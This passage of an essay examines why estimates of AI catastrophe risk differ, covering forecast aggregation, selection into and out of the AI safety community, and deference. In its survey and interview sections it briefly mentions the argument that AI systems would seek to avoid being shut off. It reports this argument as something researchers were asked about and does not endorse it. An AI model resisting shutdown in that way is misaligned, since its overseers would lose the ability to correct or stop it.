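How much averaging improves a forecast depends on how much of people's error is noise. In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) estimated this share for a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of people answered questions such as whether Serbia would become a candidate for EU membership by the end of 2011.

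They split a forecaster's error into bias, partial information and noise, and illustrate each with a game in which someone tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters give the probability of two heads. A forecaster who wrongly thinks the coin favours heads is biased. One who sees only the first toss has partial information, and will rightly say 50% after heads or 0% after tails, while someone who has seen neither toss will say 25%. A forecaster who mistakes an unrelated toss for one of the two is noisy, because their forecasts vary for reasons unrelated to the outcome.

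With forecasts on dozens of questions, a statistical model can estimate how much of the error comes from noise, bias and lack of information. Satopää and colleagues scored forecasts made 30 days before each question closed, using the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). They estimated that removing all noise would cut the score by roughly 50%, removing bias would cut it by roughly 25%, and perfect information would account for the remaining 25%.

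So the largest part of an individual forecaster's error was noise, which averaging is best at removing. But a group's average already has that benefit. In a companion paper, *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found that simple averaging worked almost entirely by reducing noise. Prediction markets and more elaborate statistical methods also reduced bias and extracted more information from the forecasts.

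The tournament's organisers assigned people at random to work alone or in teams, and some received training in probability. Training reduced noise but had no clear effect on bias, although its designers meant it to remove biases. Only teamwork clearly reduced bias. Among trained forecasters, the model's measure of bias was 0.42 for those working alone and 0.31 for those in teams, and their Brier scores were 0.19 and 0.14. But the organisers had warned the teams about groupthink and told them to question one another's forecasts, so the result doesn't show that close-knit groups in general will correct their own bias.

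Nearly all the groups of forecasters overestimated the chance that the status quo would change, which it did in about 19% of cases. Only the teams of superforecasters showed little of this bias. The bias is weak evidence that forecasts of AI catastrophe, which would be a very large change, are also too high. The tournament questions in this analysis stayed open for at most 180 days, while the catastrophe forecasts run to 2100.

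A more basic obstacle to applying this method to p(doom) is that the model needs many questions with known outcomes. Satopää and colleagues describe separating bias from noise for a single event as "difficult, arguably impossible". Agreement among forecasters doesn't help much either. They note that forecasts of the same event can be correlated because forecasters share information or misconceptions. Either could explain the narrow range of AGI dates at the Summit.

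### What happens when forecasters see each other's answers

People in AI safety read one another's estimates, so their answers are not independent. The best-known evidence that this harms group estimates is a Zurich experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, who tested 144 students in 12 sessions of 12. The students sat in separate cubicles, answered each of six questions five times, and were paid for accuracy. After each round, they saw the group's mean for two of the questions, everyone's answers for another two, and nothing about other people's answers for the remaining two.

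When students saw others' answers, their own converged and they grew more confident, but the group's average became only slightly more accurate, if at all. The truth also tended to end up nearer the edge of the range of answers, or outside it.

This doesn't show that talking made anyone less accurate. Becker uses the identity to show that if the spread of a group's answers falls and the error of its average stays the same, the average member's error must fall too. A later reanalysis of the Zurich data confirmed that it had. Becker also calculated that the experiment was too small to detect the improvement in the group's average that his theory predicted.

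*The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) reports a larger experiment in which people estimated quantities such as the calories in a meal or the number of sweets in a jar. In 13 networks of 40 people, everyone saw the average answer of four others. In another 13 networks of 40, one central person was connected to everyone else. In eight control groups, people had no contact with each other. Everyone answered, then had two chances to revise.

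In the networks without a centre, the spread of answers fell from 0.96 to 0.55 standard deviations, much as in Zurich. The error of the average also fell, from 0.70 to 0.62 overall and in 12 of the 13 networks. This was partly because people whose first answers were good tended to revise less, so others moved towards them more than they moved towards others. In the networks with a central person, the group's average was as likely to get worse as to get better, depending on what that person thought.

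*Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (Pilgrim and Becker, 2024) derives a formula for how far discussion moves a group's average. Measured in standard deviations of the initial answers, the movement equals the inequality of people's influence multiplied by the correlation between influence and error. If everyone has equal influence, discussion doesn't move the average. If inequality is 0.5 on the paper's measure and the correlation is 0.4, with overestimates counted as positive errors, discussion raises the average by 0.2 standard deviations. Discussion among the same people could therefore raise or lower their average, depending on who has more influence.

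Pilgrim and Becker then reanalysed 2,236 trials from six published experiments, including the Zurich one. Answers moved closer together in 90% of trials. Individuals usually became more accurate, even in many cases where the group's average became less accurate. Listening to the group is therefore usually sensible for someone who wants to improve their own estimate, but it can harm an outsider who wants to average the members' views, because it leaves fewer separate opinions to average.

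Other work also suggests that there is no general answer to whether discussion helps. *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020) finds no single main effect of discussion on accuracy and attributes much of the difference to who can influence whom. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalyses four data sets with 2,885 participants and finds that the shape of the network alone can't explain the results. The distribution of people's first guesses also matters, so the same network can improve accuracy on one question and reduce it on another.

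Letting people talk in small, separate groups may improve a group forecast. WBGO (2018), a public radio station, reports an experiment in which Joaquin Navajas and colleagues asked more than 4,000 people at an event to estimate figures such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Groups of five then discussed some of the questions and agreed on answers. The average from four groups was more accurate than the average of 20 people who had answered alone. Discussion may have weeded out poor answers within each group, while the groups stayed independent of one another.

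All these experiments used questions with checkable answers, on which some participants had better intuitions than others. The gain in Becker and colleagues' networks depended on accurate people being harder to sway. People with stubborn views on AI catastrophe may also be the most accurate, but nobody has shown this.

### Fewer forecasters, chosen for their record

If some people are much better forecasters than others, adding more views can dilute the good ones. A "select crowd" is a compromise between following one expert and averaging everybody. It gives the best-performing judges equal weight and the others none (Huang, Broomell and Golman, *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd*). In *The wisdom of select crowds*, Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2014) tested the method with simulations and 90 existing data sets, and found that the average of about five knowledgeable judges was very accurate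 across a wide range of conditions. Duke Fuqua's *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?* describes how to do this in practice by ranking judges on past performance and averaging only those at the top. One application was to the professional economic forecasters surveyed by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia.

When people make similar errors, a larger crowd adds little, so even a moderate difference in skill matters more than group size. Five people can then compete with fifty. With an error correlation of 0.3, the variance of the average is 0.44σ² for five people and 0.31σ² for fifty. If the best five have individual variances 30% lower than everyone else's, their average is slightly better than that of all fifty. With independent errors, their variances would have to be 90% lower to match the fifty.

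Evidence from geopolitical forecasting supports the same conclusion. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) compared prediction markets with polls of forecasters, and elite crowds with less accomplished ones. The difference between elite and ordinary crowds was substantially larger than the difference between markets and polls.

Choosing a select crowd requires a record of performance on the relevant kind of question. Huang and colleagues specify that judges' accuracy should be known and stable. No one has a record of forecasting human extinction. Selecting people for their prestige in AI safety, or for their accuracy in forecasting elections, works only if those things predict accuracy about AI. If the selectors treat agreement with their own views as a sign of competence, the select crowd could be more biased than the full one.

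### Does diversity trump ability?

Some people go further and argue that it can be proved mathematically that varied groups beat groups of the most able people. In 2004 Page and Lu Hong published a theorem that they summarised as "diversity trumps ability", and Page later wrote that it was as true as 1 + 1 = 2. The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem was wrong as stated and trivial once corrected.

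The theorem is about search. There is a finite set of possible solutions, each with a value, and one of them is best. A "problem solver" is a fixed rule that starts from any solution and moves to one at least as good, and applying the same rule again has no further effect. When several problem solvers work together, each takes over where another got stuck. Hong and Page make three main assumptions:

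- Each problem solver, working alone, sometimes fails to reach the best solution.
- Whenever the search is stuck anywhere short of the best solution, at least one problem solver can move it on.
- One problem solver has a better average performance than any other.

They conclude that, for large enough numbers, a group drawn at random will outperform an equally large group of the individually best problem solvers.

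Thompson explains the proof with a die whose six faces stand for six problem solvers, of whom number 1 is the best. Rolling the die 50 times picks a random group, which will almost certainly include all six solvers. Rolling it 10,000 times and keeping the best 50 results will almost certainly give 50 copies of number 1. By assumption, all six together always find the best solution, and copies of number 1 sometimes don't. The random group wins, but only because the members of the "best" group are identical and repeat one another's work. An employer can't hire 50 people from a pool of six applicants, and real people who get stuck in the same place can divide up the work.

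Thompson also found a counterexample to the original theorem. If two solutions have the same value, problem solvers can move back and forth between them indefinitely, so the group may never reach the best solution. The theorem needs the extra assumption that no two solutions are equally good.

Hong and Page also ran a simulation in which ten random problem solvers did better than the ten best out of 6,840. Thompson reproduced this result. But when she picked groups of ten to be as diverse as possible on Hong and Page's measure, those groups did worse than the median of 200 random groups. She concluded that randomness explained the random solvers' success, since mathematicians have long known that random choices can improve a search.

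Thompson's criticism of the theorem seems right, but the idea behind it still has some merit. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?*, a 2023 paper on models of this kind, explains that people with different search methods set off in different directions and are less likely to get stuck in the same place. The best individual searchers tend to use similar methods, except on very irregular problems. The value of variety therefore depends on the problem. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, a 2012 simulation study, notes that earlier research had found individual ability to matter more than diversity on difficult technical or mathematical problems, and diversity to matter more for estimating quantities.

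For risk estimates, though, the theorem has a bigger problem than the ones Thompson identified. Its problem solvers never move to a worse solution, so they keep good suggestions and bad ones do no harm. But a group of forecasters can't try both a 2% and a 40% risk estimate and keep the better one. Becker similarly contrasts search, where adding people keeps raising the chance that somebody finds the best solution, with estimation, where adding people brings the average closer to their shared bias. Hong and Page's argument may be more relevant to research agendas, since a research idea that fails can sometimes be dropped with little harm.

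### Whose views would help?

If the Summit's attendees and the AI researchers of 2023 had answered the same question, and their medians were still 25% and 5%, the midpoint would be 15%. It would be more accurate than the attendees' figure if the right answer were below 20%, and more accurate than the researchers' figure if it were above 10%, so between 10% and 20% it would be more accurate than both. The midpoint can never be the least accurate of the three, which makes it attractive to someone who doesn't know which group to trust. But a reader with good evidence for one side would do better to lean that way. Averaging the two medians on a log-odds scale would also give a different compromise, about 12% instead of 15%.

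Varied views improve such a forecast when the newcomers bring relevant information or make different mistakes, and when their errors are not large enough to outweigh the gain. They help most if people write down their estimates before seeing anyone else's, and if the person combining the answers assigns weight by cluster of similar people rather than by individual. In the example with ten outsiders, weighting all 69 people equally would have been worth only 4.2 independent people, compared with 5.9 when each group's average counted for half. Relevant track records should also count where they exist. Because the mean and the median can differ tenfold, it is best to choose between them before the answers come in.

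Forecasters who look varied can easily make the same mistakes. *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* warns that researchers often confuse different kinds of diversity and so draw unjustified conclusions. Hong and Page's model, for instance, concerns differences in how people represent a problem and search for solutions, which may not match differences in nationality or profession. A novelist and a physicist who both learned about AI from *AI 2027* could make nearly the same errors about it. It might be more useful to average the forecasts of two economists from the same department if one had studied how quickly firms adopt new machines and the other how research speeds up.

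## Do high estimates come from who joins and who leaves?

People in AI safety could give much higher risk estimates than everyone else even if they had never discussed the subject or read the same things about it. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million has little reason to make a career of preventing it. This selection can continue after people join, because those who come to think the risk is low may leave.

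### A filter and nothing else

Suppose every well-informed person has an estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe, and the median is 5%. On the log-odds scale, the estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5, which puts about two thirds of people between 1.2% and 19%. Suppose also that everyone whose estimate is 10% or higher joins the AI safety community, and no one else does.

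In log-odds, the population's median of 5% is −2.94 and the joining threshold of 10% is −2.20. The threshold is 0.75 above the median, or half a standard deviation, so on a bell curve about 31% of people are above it and join. Half of these joiners, about 15.5% of the population, are above the median joiner. The median joiner is therefore 1.02 standard deviations above the population's median, at a log-odds of −1.42, or about 19%.

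The joiners' median is almost four times the population's, even though nobody has changed their mind. People who stay out have a median of 2.8%, so the two groups' medians differ by a factor of seven.

| Version of the model | Joiners' median | Everyone else's median |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 19% | 2.8% |
| Standard deviation of 0.75 instead of 1.5 | 13% | 4.3% |
| Threshold of 20% instead of 10% | 31% | 3.8% |
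| Only one in 20 of those above the threshold joins | 19% | 4.9% |

The filter has an effect only if people's estimates differ. The less they differ to begin with, the closer the joiners are to everyone else, and if everyone said 5%, nobody would join. A higher threshold makes the joiners more extreme. If chance decides which eligible people join, reducing the number who join doesn't change their median estimate.

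The model also assumes that people join only because of their risk estimates, but some take jobs in AI safety because they enjoy the research, need the salary or followed a friend. If half the members had joined for reasons like these, and that half held the same mix of views as the population, the community's median would be 13%.

A gradual filter fits the answers from the Summit on Existential Security better than a sharp threshold does. If only people with estimates of about 14% or more joined, their median would be 25%, matching the Summit's, but none of them would have answered below 14%, whereas about a quarter of the Summit's attendees answered 14% or less. If the chance of joining instead rises smoothly with a person's estimate, so that someone at 50% is about eleven times as likely to join as someone at 5%, the joiners' median is again 25%. (The chance is then proportional to the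 estimate, expressed as odds, raised to the power 0.82.) The middle half of the joiners' estimates runs from 11% to 48%, close to the Summit's 14% to 50%.

The match on the median is not evidence of selection, because the factor of eleven was chosen to produce it. The spread is a slightly better test. However, under the gradual filter, six or seven of the Summit's 59 answers should be below 5%, and none were. Selection could plausibly account for most of the gap between the Summit and AI researchers, but persuasion after joining could produce similar numbers.

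The model doesn't include the true risk, so it can't show that the joiners are wrong. If the true risk is 20%, the joiners' estimates are about right and the wider population's are far too low.

### The winner's curse

To conclude that selection causes error, we need a reason to think that the people who join have made mistakes in one direction. One such reason is the winner's curse, an idea from economics. When several companies bid for an oil field, each estimates how much oil the field holds. Even if their estimates are right on average, the highest bid tends to come from a company that guessed too high, so the winner tends to overpay.

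Something similar can happen when people choose a cause. Suppose someone compares five equally important causes, and their estimates are unbiased but have independent errors of similar size. If they choose the cause with the highest estimate, they will on average overestimate its importance by 1.16 standard deviations of error, or by 1.54 if they compare ten causes. People would then tend to overrate whichever cause they work on, whether AI or pandemics. The effect should be strongest among people who compare many causes and pick the one they rate highest, which is what effective altruists try to do.

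The size of the curse depends on how much the causes differ in actual importance. If AI is far more important than the alternatives, most people will choose it whether they overestimate or underestimate its importance, so their errors will roughly cancel. A careful person can also correct for the curse before choosing a cause by moving each estimate towards what they would expect of a typical cause.

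Whether a cause seems important enough to join also depends on more than the probability of a catastrophe. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 3% might join because they find even that horrifying, or because few other people work on the problem. Someone who puts it at 99% might stay away because they think nothing can be done. Both cases would weaken the link between joining and overestimating the risk.

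### Do people worry more because they know more?

A common defence of high estimates is that people in AI safety have studied the subject and most other researchers haven't. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, which reports a survey by Severin Field, seems to support this. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. Of those who gave their job, about two thirds were academic researchers, 16% worked in industry, and 9% worked on AI safety. Most of the AI safety group came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

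Respondents rated how well they knew four safety terms and four terms from ordinary machine learning. Most (63%) had never heard of the safety term "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. It is the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. People who knew the term better were less inclined to agree that catastrophic risks from AI are "generally overstated" (correlation −0.23). Among those who knew "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

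A correlation of −0.23 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers, and much of the correlation could come from the few safety researchers in the sample. On a five-point scale, their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57, while everyone else's was about 3.3, a gap of 1.43 standard deviations. If they were also 1.5 standard deviations more familiar with instrumental convergence than everyone else, this group, which makes up 9% of the sample, would produce a correlation of −0.18 on its own (0.09 × 0.91 × 1.43 × 1.5), even with no relationship between knowledge and concern among everyone else. People who win a fellowship in AI safety will know its vocabulary and take the risks seriously, but that doesn't show whether they learned the vocabulary or became concerned first.

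Field also found that the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning. Blaming their concern on ignorance of how AI works would be just as poor an inference, and it fits badly with interviews that Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, held with 97 AI researchers in early 2022. Gates (2022), in *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, reports that those who rejected the arguments for AI risk had published less influential work on average, as measured by citations. Those who accepted them tended to be at higher-ranked universities, though Gates tested many such relationships without adjusting for the number of tests.

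If knowledge raises concern, teaching people something should raise it too. Field tested this on a small scale by randomly giving each respondent one of four readings. Three warned about AI or other powerful technologies, and the fourth was a news article about AI that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Concern rose slightly after the readings, but the data were too weak to show that the readings caused the rise. This counts against the idea that sceptics need only hear the argument once, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of months of study, because the readings took under five minutes.

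### Before and after

Gates gave researchers much more exposure to arguments about AI risk, in interviews of 40 to 60 minutes. The invitations didn't mention AI safety, so most of the people who accepted had not chosen to discuss it. Gates presented arguments that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that they will have an incentive to avoid being shut off. Five or six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers to ask whether the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. Of the 82 who replied, 51% said yes, and 15% said it had led them to do something new in their work.

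Half of the researchers reported a lasting effect from a single conversation, which suggests that many of them had not already considered the arguments and settled on a firm view. But they weren't asked which way their beliefs had moved, and there was no comparison group. Researchers who had already heard of AI safety were somewhat more likely to accept the arguments, as in Field's survey, which also fits either explanation. Gates found that a researcher's initial sympathy for the arguments didn't predict whether the interview would have a lasting effect.

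*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a poll at Harvard in which 89 people answered the same question before and after hearing Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. The moderator put counterarguments to him. Of the 35 people who changed their answers, 29 raised them and six lowered them. The mean answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

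| How much people had already heard of the arguments | Number | Moved up | Moved down | Average change, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers became more worried after an hour of argument, as the first reading of Field's result predicts. The other participants' results support that reading less well. If knowledge steadily raised concern, the people who knew most should have started out most worried, but prior familiarity had no significant relationship with starting estimates. By the end, the more familiar people gave lower estimates than the less familiar.

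Even this is hard to interpret, because everyone in the audience had chosen to come. People who know little about AI risk may attend such a talk only if they are already anxious, while people who know a lot might come to argue. That could hide a real link between knowledge and concern in the wider population. Soares also both gave the talk and helped write the study, so some listeners may have felt pressure to agree with him. Still, before he spoke, the audience's mean was already 34 points above that of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023, and his event added six more. Differences in wording and date account for some of the 34-point gap, but who attended probably mattered more than what they heard that evening.

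Safety courses would be a better test, because they last for weeks and some of their students go on to join the field. BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety training, followed up students from its 2022 alignment course, for which it had made 342 offers from 450 applications. The share of participants working on AI safety rose from 5% at the start to 37% later, an increase of about 105 people. The organisers credited the course with only about 20 of these moves and thought it had mainly sped up the others, who were already interested. By this estimate, selection accounted for roughly four fifths of the apparent effect.

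The comparison was of careers, though, and someone can change jobs without changing their risk estimate. The organisers of Alignment Jams, a series of short research events, surveyed participants' attitudes before and after two of them, but in a comment under *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* they offered to share the surveys only privately. A course could get much better evidence by asking all its applicants for a risk estimate and asking again a year later. The applicants it turned down would make a rough comparison group.

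The evidence so far suggests that some people become more worried when they encounter the arguments, especially if they knew little beforehand, and that people who are already worried are more likely to seek the arguments out. No available study shows how much each effect contributes to the safety community's high median risk estimate.

### When worried people resign

Departures can change a group's estimates as much as arrivals. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years training AI models there and at OpenAI. According to BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), he accused both companies of racing towards AI that can improve itself, and left the industry. A month later, the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio urged researchers who put safety first to leave the frontier companies in an open letter (*Bengio*, 2026). LawZero, a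 nonprofit he founded, could employ some of them.

If the most worried people leave a company, the average risk estimate among its staff falls. The effect on the group they join depends on how worried its members already are. Suppose a company has 100 staff with an average estimate of 10%. Ten of them, each at 30%, move to an outside group of 50 with an average of 25%, and nobody in either group revises their estimate. The company's average falls to 7.8% and the outside group's rises to 25.8%, so the two appear to have moved apart. If the outside group had started at 40%, its average would fall to 38.3%, and both groups would seem to have become less worried.

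This arithmetic matters only if the people who leave are more worried than those who stay, and the events at Anthropic make that doubtful. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science research, publicly agreed with Coxon. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Hubinger's estimate that AI has a more than 10% chance of killing all humans within a decade. Hubinger stayed at Anthropic, though he added that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) notes that other important staff members also endorsed the warning. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes elite researchers leading a revolt from within their companies.

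Two people with the same risk estimate can therefore make opposite choices. Coxon thought that many of his colleagues saw the danger but carried on because a competitor would move faster if they stopped. Bengio asks people to leave, but accepts that staff have more information and resources than outsiders and may do some good with them. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026), a Chinese commentary on New York magazine's interviews with eight former employees of leading AI companies, concludes that they had known of the risks all along, that some had joined because of them, and that they later lost trust in the companies.

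If that is typical, resignations filter people by trust in their employer rather than by p(doom). Those who stay might give about the same estimates of extinction risk as those who leave, but be more likely to believe that their employer is handling the problem well. Money also affects who leaves. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Coxon gave up his equity to leave, and people with more to lose, or with families to support, may stay despite the same worries. A resignation can affect who joins, too. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, describe a surge of public attention to AI risk after Coxon's announcement. That attention probably discouraged some worried people from taking jobs at the companies and drew others to safety groups.

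Departures from the safety community itself attract far less attention, and they could push its estimates up. Suppose everyone in a group puts the risk at 12%. After ambiguous new evidence, half of them move up by 0.6 in log-odds, to 20%, and half move down by the same amount, to 7%. If those who now think the risk is below 10% find other work, the group's average rises from 12% to 20%, even though the evidence favored neither direction. Finding out how often this happens would take a survey of people who have left AI safety. Some of them surely left for better pay or because they were exhausted, and a few may have left because they had lost hope, which would lower the average among those who stayed.

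### Other groups have filters too

Defenders of the community reply that selection affects everyone else's estimates as well. People who think AI is likely to kill them may avoid jobs building it, so a company's engineers may be unusually unworried. In Field's survey, respondents from industry were the most likely to say that catastrophic risks are overstated, though there were fewer than 20 of them. The Harvard study makes the same point about AI researchers in general, whose choice of career could incline them towards low estimates. General forecasters may also be selected, because any who came to see AI as the greatest danger might have moved into AI safety and stopped counting as general forecasters.

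Bengio's letter gives a first-hand account of how this can happen. He writes that for years he played down colleagues' warnings because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm, and told himself that the danger was remote and others would fix it. After the release of ChatGPT, he changed his mind and devoted himself to reducing the risks. His views were first evidence of low concern among leading AI researchers, then of high concern among safety advocates. A survey taken after such a move would find one fewer person in the unworried group, however good his reasons for changing.

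Still, how much departures lower a group's median depends on what share of its worried members leave. In the first version of the model, where everyone above the threshold joins, the people left behind have a median of 2.8%, compared with 5% for the whole population. When only one in 20 of the eligible people joins, the rest have a median of 4.9%. The second case is closer to reality for AI researchers, who far outnumber people in AI safety. Losing a few hundred worried colleagues would hardly change their median, even if those colleagues made up most of the safety community. So "they are selected too" is a weak reply if it refers only to researchers who have left to work on safety, but a stronger one if it refers to who entered AI research in the first place or who answers surveys about it.

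Superforecasters are a much smaller group, so losing a few dozen could shift the group's estimates. But the organisers of forecasting tournaments chose them for their accuracy on other questions, regardless of their views on AI. Their estimates of AI risk are therefore less likely to have affected who was chosen, though they could still lean the same way for another reason, such as a habit of betting on the status quo. By contrast, concern about AI is close to a requirement for joining the safety community.

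## Do deference and social pressure move the numbers?

People who join the AI safety community soon hear other members' estimates of the risk. Some defer, adopting another person's estimate instead of forming their own. This is often sensible, since someone with a week to study the question may get closer to the truth by copying a specialist than by starting from nothing. But if many people defer, listeners can mistake the copied estimates for independent ones.

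### How a group can lock onto the wrong answer

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows that copying can lead a whole group to the wrong choice even if everyone in it reasons well. In an informational cascade, each person does best to copy the people who chose before them, whatever their own information suggests.

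Imagine people choosing in turn between two answers. Each has a private clue that points to the right answer 70% of the time, and can see earlier choices but not earlier clues. Ann goes first and follows her clue. Bob can work out Ann's clue from her choice. If his clue conflicts with hers, the evidence is evenly balanced, and he goes with his own. Carol is third. If Ann and Bob chose the same answer, their two clues outweigh her one, so she copies them even if her clue points the other way. Dan therefore can't infer Carol's clue from her choice, which leaves him and everyone after him in the same position she was in.

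Ann and Bob are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. In the other 42% of cases, their clues cancel out and Carol decides as though she were first. The group therefore settles on the wrong answer in 0.09/(0.09 + 0.49) of cases, or about 15.5%. That is better than the 30% error rate of someone deciding alone. But if 59 people each wrote down what their own clue suggested, a majority vote would be wrong only about 0.06% of the time.

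The error rate depends on how people break ties and on who speaks first. In the 1992 model, people break ties by tossing a coin, which raises the error rate to 24.7%. If Ann speaks first and everyone knows her clue is right 71% of the time, Bob should copy her even when his own clue disagrees. Everyone else then copies her too, so the group is wrong 29% of the time. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a later survey of the field, mentions that judges in the ancient Hebrew high court voted in reverse order of seniority, which stopped the most respected judges from swaying the rest.

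An outsider can easily overrate the agreement that a cascade produces. If the first ten people all choose the same answer, only two clues support it, and the odds that it is right are about 5.4 to 1. Someone who mistook the ten choices for ten independent clues would put the odds at about 4,800 to 1. In the model in *Learning to Unlearn* (2025), such an observer's confidence can keep growing without limit after the choices have stopped carrying information. Real people seem prone to this mistake. In *An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning* (2019), people herded more when they saw more of other people's choices, on wrong answers as well as right ones.

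Risk estimates differ from these choices because people can move a probability by a few points in response to their own evidence, so listeners still learn something from each answer. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that, if clues are right 70% of the time, the typical error of the group's final answer falls from 0.5 to less than 0.2 when people can choose from five evenly spaced answers between 0 and 1 instead of three. But if the clues are right only 51% of the time, even 49 options are no better than three, because everyone settles at or near the middle. Private evidence about the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is probably weak, so a finer scale may not help much if people round their answers to 10% or 50%.

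Deference can distort risk estimates when people count the same evidence twice. Suppose everyone starts with an estimate of 5%, and Ann finds an argument that raises hers by 1 in log-odds, to 12.5%. Bob has no evidence and adopts her figure. Carol hears both, mistakes them for independent findings and raises her estimate by 2 in log-odds, to 28%, although both figures rest on Ann's argument. If the argument had lowered Ann's log-odds by 1 instead, she and Bob would have said 1.9% and Carol 0.7%. This kind of deference exaggerates the first source's shift in either direction, so it can explain why a group's estimates are extreme, but not why they are high rather than low.

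### Who people said they followed

*Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reports an October 2022 survey in which 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong said whom they deferred to most, second most and third most about when advanced AI would arrive. Clarke had suspected in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* that few people who quoted dates had worked them out themselves, and that everything the community knew about timelines might come from about ten people.

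Respondents most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, then a major funder of AI safety. They named each at least twice as often as anyone else. Kokotajlo, Yudkowsky, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy came next. Clarke grouped Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano because their views depended on similar assumptions or arguments, so a person who consulted all three would have had fewer than three independent opinions.

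The number of people who named themselves is evidence against the idea that the community only copies. But Clarke thought that people with their own views might have been keener to respond, because having them is "cool", and a reader suggested that the survey showed whom people *claim* to defer to. People may not know how much they defer. One forum user admitted that even their own views were largely shaped by hearing that Cotra said 2040 or 2050 and Kokotajlo said five or seven years. Clarke also suspected that some of the less popular sources deferred to the popular ones, which would mean the survey understates copying.

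Respondents chose to take part. They answered a month before the release of ChatGPT, so the list of names is probably out of date. The survey recorded whom people deferred to, but not how much this changed their timelines. It covered timelines rather than p(doom), though Clarke thought that discussions of p(doom) would benefit from the same openness about sources.

Deferring to others can also spread good information. A commenter on Clarke's earlier post recalled hearing from over a dozen people in 2018 that AI would soon reach a certain level of ability. They believed it because smart people they trusted had said so, and almost none of them could explain the reasoning. The commenter traced part of the chain back to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, and remembered that the prediction came true about a year later.

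Another commenter described the reverse habit, "anti-deference", or rejecting a view because of who holds it. If the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus says deep learning can't produce AGI, people who don't take him seriously might react by expecting AGI sooner. That would bias forecasts toward earlier dates, but the commenter offered no evidence of how often it happens.

### A consensus that most people did not share

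People can also defer to a majority that does not exist. In 2024 AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, nearly all recruited through a post on LessWrong. Respondents rated their agreement with a series of statements on a five-point scale, then rated how far they thought the alignment community as a whole agreed (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024, *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*).

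Survey respondents thought their community held more dramatic views than they themselves reported. Most did not expect AGI within five years, but they thought the community did. They also expected their colleagues to see work on making AI more capable as incompatible with alignment research, though most respondents rejected that idea.

They were much better at predicting which research directions their colleagues found promising. They knew that the favourites were evaluations, which test what models can do, and interpretability, which studies how models work inside, and that highly theoretical work was the least popular. One possible reason is that papers, job advertisements and grants show what people want to work on, while people who think AGI is close may dominate conversations about when it will arrive. Those conversations could then give researchers a distorted picture of when their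 colleagues expect AGI.

A mistaken belief about what most colleagues think can shift a researcher's estimate. A researcher might put AGI ten years away on her own evidence but believe her colleagues say four. If she gives their supposed view one third of the weight, she will say eight years. If all her colleagues do the same, the group will give earlier dates than their own evidence supports, because they are deferring to an opinion that hardly anyone holds.

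The survey can't show whether this happened. A researcher who says eight years while believing that others say four could have started at ten and moved, or been at eight all along. The gap between people's own answers and their guesses about others' answers does show that they had not simply adopted the consensus they imagined. To measure how much that imagined consensus influences them, someone would have to tell a random half of the researchers what their colleagues really think and see whether their own answers change.

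The misjudgment may also be smaller than it looks. When respondents guessed what "the community" believed, they may have thought of its best-known writers, who could well have expected AGI sooner than the respondents did. Most respondents were under 30, and about 60% had been involved in the field for less than two years. Berg and colleagues have a stake in some of their conclusions, since AE Studio promotes neglected approaches to alignment and reads the results as support for them, but that gives them no obvious reason to misreport views about when AGI will arrive.

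### What people say about pressure

Deference can be voluntary, but social pressure makes people say or study something for the sake of their friendships, reputation or income. The evidence for social pressure in AI safety is mostly personal testimony.

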